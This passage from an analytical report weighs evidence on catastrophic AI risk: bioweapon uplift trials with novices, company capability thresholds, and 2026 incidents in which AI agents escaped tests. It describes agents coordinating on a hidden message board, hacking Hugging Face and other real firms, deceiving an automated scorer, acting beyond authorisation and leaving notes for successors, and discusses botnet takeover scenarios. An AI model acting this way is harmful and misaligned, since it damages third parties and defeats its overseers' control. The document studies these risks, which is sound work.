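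The prediction could be proved wrong, which is a strength, but it would be hard to test clearly. In the simulated experts' estimates, attempts rise only from 200 to 250, and ransomware figures can change by far more than that from year to year. Attackers, defences and AI models are all changing at once, so even a large rise might have another cause. A trial that gives only some attackers AI avoids this problem, at least for steps researchers can reproduce safely.

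### What AI companies publish

AI companies are well placed to build such models because they test their systems before release and see how people use them. Sixteen developers signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and companies have since published frameworks for managing severe risks. The frameworks usually set a level of a given ability, such as hacking, at which the company must add safeguards, but they don't estimate how much harm would follow with or without them.

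Touzet and colleagues found that public risk estimates, including those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, mostly measure only what a model can do. Published scenarios from companies and academics tend to cover one subject, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually leave out some of the steps between the AI system and the harm. Outsiders can therefore see evidence about a model's capabilities but often can't tell what the company assumes about the attackers, the defences or the damage.

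Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed scenario could help an attacker. But SaferAI published its numbers without giving instructions for an attack, and said it did so to let experts find exactly where they disagree. Because its calculations are public, readers can discover that two of its estimates assume a 10% success rate, while the model gives 6.4%. Outsiders can't find such a mistake when a company publishes only a test score and a list of safeguards.

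## Trials of one link in the biological weapons scenario

SaferAI does not yet have controlled trials to compare with its cyberattack estimates, but researchers have already run a large trial on one important link in the biological weapons scenario. In outline, the scenario has five steps: a person wants to cause mass harm, gets help from an AI model, succeeds at practical laboratory work, and carries out a release, and many people die.

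| Link | How far anyone has checked it |
|---|---|
| Someone who wants to cause mass harm tries to do it this way | Experts' judgement, partly from past plots |
| AI's help leads to a better plan | Role-playing exercise |
| AI's help leads to success in the laboratory | Randomised trial with a harmless virus |
| Success in the laboratory leads to a release | Experts' judgement |
| The release leads to mass deaths | Experts' judgement |

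Nobody can ethically test the last two links, and researchers can test the laboratory link only with harmless substitutes. *Bio hazards* (2026), a magazine article, explains that making parts of a weapon to show that AI helps would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers at Microsoft faced a similar limit when studying how DNA suppliers screen orders. They designed altered sequences on a computer but never made any, after a warning that making them might be seen as weapons development.

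### Plans and exam questions

The first tests covered only the planning of an attack, not its execution. In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND published an exercise in which teams of researchers played attackers and planned a biological attack. As Carpenter and colleagues recount, a language model made little appreciable difference to the teams. The models used in the exercise were much weaker than today's.

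Models then improved quickly on written tests. By early 2025, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested whether novices could use such abilities on a computer. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or to about three and a half times the original level. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On one benchmark, which asked for long written answers, AI made no clear difference.

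Novices also seem to leave much of a model's ability unused. *Bio hazards* reports that on one virology test, experts scored 22% on average, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored 55% to 61%. Some of the gap between the novices and the models may be because the novices used older models.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical work. The study recruited 153 people in the Boston area with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI beforehand. Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. They worked alone and were given goals but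 no instructions. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety filters that screen for dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed three core tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If two more people with AI had finished, their group would have had the higher success rate. People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

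Most of the secondary results favoured the AI group, which had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the difference in this task was statistically significant. That comparison is weaker evidence because it excludes people who dropped out after random assignment, and having AI may have affected who stayed.

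The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they chose after seeing the results, and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The effect was small partly because novices struggled to recognise bad advice. Joe Torres, a senior author of the study, says in *Bio hazards* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants who used AI more did no better than those who used it less, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

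### What a null result rules out

The trial had less power to detect an effect than its designers intended. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer people finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

If AI tripled the odds of success, a trial like this would miss the effect 27% of the time. If AI did nothing, the trial would find no significant difference about 95% of the time. A null result therefore multiplies the odds that AI has this effect rather than none by a likelihood ratio of about 0.28 (0.27 / 0.95). For a doubling, the ratio is about 0.67. Someone who expected AI to turn novices into competent virologists should change their mind, but someone who expected a modest benefit has little reason to.

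The result is more informative in percentage points. A standard calculation from the counts puts AI's effect on the share who finish between a loss of about 10 points and a gain of about 7. So the AI of mid-2025 probably didn't enable 10 more in every 100 such people to finish. But so few people succeed without AI that a gain of a few points could still double the number who do.

The trial lowers the probability of every scenario in which a novice relies on a model from that period for practical laboratory work, whatever the novice's motive or later plans, because all these scenarios share that link. It doesn't affect scenarios about trained virologists, government programmes or later models. Luca Righetti, who worked on the trial, writes in the METR post that the trial directly addressed only one threat model and that trials with teams of experts will be much harder to run.

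The participants had easier work than a real attacker in some ways, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports an earlier and much smaller trial, recommends that future studies concentrate on how AI helps instead of on statistical significance. The record of intermediate steps is useful for that purpose.

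Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of trial participants would finish without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, while the superforecasters gave 8% and 16%. The experts were too pessimistic about this link, which is a reason for caution about links supported only by expert judgement.

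Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### From a trial result to the risk of an epidemic

Parry and colleagues also asked what a more alarming trial result would mean. If 25% of novices finished with AI and 5% without, the median forecast for the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. Novices would succeed five times as often with AI, but the risk would only slightly more than double. That would make sense if about a third of the risk rose in proportion to novices' success and the rest stayed the same (0.1% × 5 + 0.2% = 0.7%). The forecast also covers laboratory accidents, which don't depend on novices with bad intentions.

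Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, makes the same kind of conversion with an explicit model, limited to epidemics that lone attackers or very small groups cause deliberately. Six quantities multiply together:

expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × not being stopped × share who try × chance of an epidemic × deaths

Righetti imagines a trial in which AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a dangerous virus by 10 percentage points, and a second study in which it helps people write worrying plans. Given those results, the estimated annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% (90% range: 0.15% to 13%), and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

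The table gives Righetti's central values for the quantities that differ between groups. Where there are two figures, the second applies if AI has passed both tests.

| | Doctorates in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Others with enough money |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20%, 40% | 1%, 11% | 0.1%, 1% |
| Not being stopped | 67% | 33% | 33% |
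| Number who try each year, per million able to | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.03, 0.06 | 0.01, 0.02 |

(Righetti's summary labels the third row as the share who would be stopped, but the published totals fit better if it is the share who would not.)

If an attempt has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, multiplying these values gives an annual probability of about 0.17% without AI and 1.4% with it. Righetti's figures differ slightly because they come from a simulation.

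The imagined laboratory trial would measure only one of the changes in the table, the rise from 1% to 11% among graduates. That change alone raises the annual probability from 0.17% to 0.57%, a third of the full increase. For the other two thirds, AI would also have to double the success rate of people with doctorates and raise everyone else's tenfold, and people without doctorates would have to become twice as likely to try. No laboratory trial can measure that last change, because it concerns motivation.

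The same arithmetic shows how much risk the real trial doesn't rule out. If AI multiplied the success of everyone without a doctorate by 2.62, the top of the confidence interval, the annual probability would rise from 0.17% to about 0.26%. The trial also didn't include people with doctorates, who on these figures account for about 70% of the risk without AI.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, close to Righetti's. But the reviewers were estimating quantities in a model Righetti designed, so their agreement is weak evidence that the model is right.

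### Company thresholds and sudden changes

AI companies have to make these judgements for models much newer than the ones in the trial. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher.

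Anthropic's conclusion doesn't contradict the trial, because the models are different. But Hong and colleagues measured what novices achieved, while Anthropic used its own evaluations to infer what they could achieve. The trial was also run without safety filters, whereas Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a public version with strong biological safeguards and a less restricted one for organisations that apply for access. An attacker would have to get past those controls first.

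In November 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 was also below the higher threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but doubts the method. In one exercise, expert teams used the model for a research task and graders assessed their reports. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz asks what score would have crossed the threshold, and isn't convinced that such tests would catch a sudden change in advance.

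That doubt is reasonable because when a task requires several steps to succeed, steady progress on each can produce a sudden rise in overall success. If five independent steps each have a 50% chance of working, all five work 3% of the time. At 80% each, all five work 33% of the time, and at 90%, 59%. The AI group in the trial was ahead at almost every intermediate step but not in the final result. This could be an early stage of such progress, or the last steps could be hard in a way that AI can't help with.

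Separately, Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic narrowed the definition of the higher threshold in August to whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. He considers that a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at it. A model that made dangerous work easier in some other way might not meet the threshold.

Trials are too slow to settle such questions before each release. According to the METR post, the Boston trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models during it. Righetti proposes about two large trials a year to check whether the quicker tests are still reliable, and wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. This approach works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded the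 model.

Hong's team planned a follow-up trial for later in 2026. Torres says newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong answers, the fault that held back many participants in 2025. But Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7% of novices with AI to finish the core tasks in a 2026 trial, rising to 11% by 2030. They had overestimated the 2025 result, so they may have overcorrected.

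## AI agents that broke out of tests in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into real organisations' computers during tests, although nobody had asked them to attack those organisations. Until recently, the evidence for loss-of-control scenarios, in which AI systems rather than people using AI do the damage, was mostly argument and laboratory exercises.

### A pathway with its middle missing

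*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six kinds of catastrophe, each as a hazard, an event and a consequence. For a sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is that it makes biological weapons and builds drones, and the consequence is human extinction. Chin takes this story from a work of fiction, and admits that people who warn of the scenario typically don't spell out the physical steps. They argue instead that catastrophe is the default outcome once a superintelligence exists.

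Chin offers the Chilean coup of 1973 as a historical parallel. The army overthrew an elected government within months of that government gaining votes. But the army already had weapons and soldiers. An AI system in a data centre would have to acquire comparable power, and the pathway leaves out most of the steps for doing so.

Five links would fill much of the gap. The AI would have to be able to enter defended computer systems, act beyond what anyone had authorised, pursue goals other than its assigned task, persist and spread, and cause large-scale harm. The 2026 incidents provide evidence on the first four.

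### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

OpenAI measures its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of data. In July 2026, it ran these tests with some safeguards switched off. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describe what happened instead. METR carried out its investigation with the safety group Redwood Research.

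Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. On 8 July, agents stuck on them began leaving messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software. METR counted roughly 1,200 participating agents and more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% took part. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and, according to an OpenAI technical report, downloaded four private collections of code.

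Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task, so stealing answers was not their main aim. They expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, so they organised large projects to deceive it and attacked Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so these efforts did not improve their scores.

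In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to the same kind of activity, and they advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI detected the July attack on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced a breach. Kraus found it implausible that nobody in the Sable story suspects an AI. In this case people did notice warning signs, but the leaders who handled the response in early July did not grasp what they meant.

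OpenAI reports that its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning was not running on these tests, and that it would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been. In later tests, the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT reduced agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But a swarm can grow from very few agents, and this message board began with a single request for help. If 10% of agents would attack infrastructure without these protections and 0.1% with them, 30 out of 30,000 protected agents would still do so.

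### Incidents at three other companies

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. In September, it published an assessment that added a fourth. In all four, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the test was misconfigured and gave it access.

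- *Claude Mythos 5* uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to reach a security company's database.
- *Claude Opus 4.7* attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- *An internal research model* broke into unrelated organisations' systems, then stopped when it realised they were real.
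- *An early version of Claude Opus 4.6* broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless about harm. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything.

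The company tested whether the models acted on their stated beliefs by restarting them from the middle of the incidents with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the signs that the internet was real became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The internal model's good behaviour may have been luck, since it kept attacking in most of its reruns.

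Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious, so such incidents were rare in its testing. The search doesn't measure how often a model would misbehave if it had the chance, because fewer than 2% of the transcripts showed enough sign of internet access to need a second look. In a simulated version of the repository incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

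Misconfiguration also can't explain every case. In a separate exercise, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Meta and Google confirmed similar events, which were reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Neither case has had an outside investigation as detailed as METR's, so they add to the number of known incidents more than they help explain the causes.

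### The five links at the end of 2026

| Link | Status | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Entering defended systems | Observed in the world | Success against alert, well-prepared defenders |
| Acting beyond what anyone authorised | Observed in the world | How often it happens in ordinary use, with safeguards on |
| Pursuing goals other than the assigned task | Disputed | A goal that outlasts the task |
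| Persisting and spreading | Partly observed | Survival outside the developer's own computers |
| Causing harm on a large scale | Judged by experts, who disagree | Any example |

The attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence for the first link, because the target was a real company. But the agents found working passwords that other people had left exposed on the internet, so the attack doesn't show what the agents could do against a well-defended organisation that was expecting them.

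On the fourth link, the activity outlived any single agent in the sense that agents named successors and left them notes. OpenAI wiped the first message board when it rebuilt the software service in early July, but agents had set up another within about a day of the tests restarting. The company had trained the main model while agents were using the first board, so the model may have learned to use message boards in training.

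But OpenAI itself had launched the agents that joined, on computers it was paying for. The attack on Hugging Face died down when many of their runs ended on 12 July, although agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. A swarm that can recruit only from a developer's test runs is much easier to stop than one that runs on stolen machines.

The incidents also differ from Chin's pathway, which attributes sudden loss of control to a single agent. The most serious case involved hundreds of agents that shared discoveries and divided up the work. Working together, many agents could do things that none had managed alone, so testing one agent at a time could miss the danger.

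Even if all five links occurred, they would lead only to a very damaging cyberattack. Chin's scenario also requires a superintelligence, biological weapons and drones, and these incidents provide no evidence about those steps.

### The task, or something beyond it

OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot" and evidence that loss of control is now possible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes further, describing the agents as "a fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group (quoted in Tom's Guide, *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*). On this reading, people have now observed the early links of a takeover scenario.

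The other reading is that the tests were badly built and the agents were doing what they had been set to do. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as a by-product of trying to solve the tests. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* describes an agent that pursued its objective far beyond what researchers intended. An agent that has to find a solution, cannot find one and has no accepted way to give up will try increasingly strange approaches.

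Both sides can accept that the agents broke in and exceeded their authority, but they disagree about the third link, whether the agents had goals other than the assigned task. The answer also affects the later links, because an agent would have a reason to keep running after the test only if it had a goal beyond passing, such as power or survival.

Much of the evidence fits the second reading well. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The trouble was therefore concentrated in tasks that the agents couldn't solve honestly.

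The agents' attempts at deception don't help to decide between the readings, though they look more sinister. METR found small-scale attempts in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, in which agents disguised some of their commands to fool the automated scorer. An agent with dangerous long-term goals might falsify its records, but so might one whose only goal was to pass the test, so the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1.

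Some agents helped others even when this hurt their chances of completing their own tasks, which is harder to explain as just trying to get a good score. Some took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own task, in order to gain information for the group. Others stopped working on their tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the "swarm".

A third possibility lies between the two readings. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams and believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of that training. If so, the agents may have kept working as a team in tests where they were supposed to work alone. Their goal would then extend beyond the assigned task to other agents' tasks, but it would still be to pass tests.

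Some agents read the message board, described the attack as unethical and left. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The agents seem to have influenced one another rather than followed a single plan. Most of the 700 attackers also ran on the same model and read the same messages, so together they may provide little more than one independent piece of evidence about what AI systems want.

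Tests of hacking ability also don't explain all of the behaviour. OpenAI's technical report traces it back to 8 May, when an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet but couldn't open the linked files. To finish the task, it tried to break through the software service and reach the internet, though nobody had asked it to hack anything.

Researchers could test the third link more directly. They could let agents finish a task and see whether the agents keep gathering passwords that no remaining task requires, or move an agent to unrelated work and see whether it returns to the old project. They could also reward agents for reporting that a task is impossible, as OpenAI now plans to do. If the break-ins then stopped, even where agents had no reason to think anyone was watching, that would support the second reading. If agents stopped cheating on the tests but kept a hidden message board,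 that would support the first.

METR's evidence has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on one week in July, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report says so. An agent's written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of its goals. Anthropic learned this in July, when it took Claude's statements about being in a simulation too literally.

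### A botnet that takes over the internet

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, partly because of the July incident. He fears that in six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers under common control), perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

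The forecast requires a swarm that is more capable than the one in July and about as badly aligned. The first condition seems likely to be met, since OpenAI warned in August that its next models, Astra, might have "cyber-critical capabilities". The evidence for the second is mixed. Anthropic's newer models behaved badly less often in the simulated incident, but if 30% of agents did so, a swarm would still have many members.

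Security specialists interviewed for *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, questioned the later links. Numa Dhamani of iVerify, a security company, pointed out that the internet consists of many different networks and technologies, and asked what taking it over would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, called the idea far-fetched and complained that anyone can invent endless plots "if you don't have to show your predicates". Amodei gives a beginning and an end but few of the steps between them, and the same objection applies to the 15 million combinations on the map of AI futures.

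Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, said one difficulty is that AI agents need a model and a lot of computing power, whereas an ordinary botnet costs almost nothing to run once it has hijacked its machines. A company can cut off agents that use its model, and even if they use one that anybody can download, somebody has to pay for the computing.

Cost alone might not prevent an attack on the scale Amodei describes. If breaking into a company's network took $1,000 of computing (an invented figure), attacking 100,000 networks would cost $100 million, a tiny amount compared with hundreds of billions in damage. Even at $100,000 each, the total would be $10 billion. A swarm also wouldn't need to run a model on every hijacked machine, because agents on some machines could direct ordinary malicious software on the rest. Lee's stronger point is that the agents need computing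 power from somewhere, and whoever supplies it may notice.

Other specialists thought the agents were a real danger even if they couldn't take over the entire internet. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to have a global effect. By the extension rule, a swarm that takes over a large part of the internet must be at least as likely as one that takes over all of it. Refuting the claim of a full takeover therefore doesn't rule out a partial one, which could cause most of the damage.

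In November a series of technology failures in the United States revived the botnet story. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators and companies traced the failures to ordinary causes, including a router installation at the aviation authority and a software bug at JPMorgan Chase. They show that computer faults can be very disruptive, but they are not evidence that AI agents are causing such faults. Amodei's forecast covers March to September 2027, so it is too early to call it wrong.

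### The fire that physics ruled out

Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* replies to Amodei with a comparison from 1942. Scientists on what became the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic explosion could set off a nuclear reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reaction could not release energy faster than the air would lose it, and the first bomb test went ahead in 1945.

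This calculation was so useful because every version of the disaster depended on the same link, no matter who exploded the bomb or where. The fire could spread only if each unit of energy from the reaction led, on average, to the release of at least one more. If the figure had been 0.6, one unit would have led to 0.6 more, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 units before the reaction died out. At any figure above 1, the reaction would have kept growing until something else stopped it.

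The reply uses the story to argue that analysts should judge capability, likelihood and consequences separately. It also warns that when people weigh a risk of extinction, almost any sacrifice to avoid it seems acceptable. Both points are sound, but the second has little to do with the botnet forecast, which is about money rather than extinction.

The comparison also does less to refute Amodei than the title suggests. Scientists in 1942 took seriously the idea that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere without needing proof that it would, and they had to satisfy themselves that it wouldn't before they tested the bomb. A prediction that a swarm will take over the internet within a year needs much better evidence than Amodei gives. But by the standard applied to the bomb, a company that wants to build a more capable swarm should have evidence that the swarm will stay under control.

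A botnet has a threshold much like that of the atmosphere. If each hijacked machine leads to 0.9 more hijackings on average before someone cleans it, an outbreak that starts with 100 machines reaches about 1,000 in total and dies out. If the average is 1.1, the outbreak grows until it runs short of vulnerable machines. In principle, an analyst could settle whether a botnet can spread by estimating this average.

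In practice the estimate would keep changing, because a botnet's spread depends on which flaws the attackers know, how quickly people repair them and how each side reacts to the other. The properties of nitrogen, by contrast, are the same everywhere and don't change in response to a bomb. A newly discovered flaw could move the botnet figure from 0.9 to 1.1 overnight. The 1942 method works when the margin of safety is larger than the uncertainty in the inputs, and for a botnet it probably isn't.

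Calculation is more useful for testing links that depend on physical limits. A computer with no connection to any network cannot attack one, however clever the AI on it is, unless a person carries something from it to a networked computer. Engineers can calculate how many agents a given supply of chips could run, which limits the size of a swarm, although more efficient models would raise that limit. Mathematicians can prove that a small program never passes on certain data, provided the hardware works as they assume.

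In July, OpenAI was relying on a barrier around its agents that it had tested and validated. The barrier included a service with its own internet connection, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in that service. Testing can show that a barrier has held so far, but it can't rule out a particular escape route the way a proof or a missing network cable can.

Nobody has an equation that links a model's training to its goals. Experiments can estimate how often a model exceeds its instructions, but only in situations that researchers think to create. Anthropic's tests before release had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.
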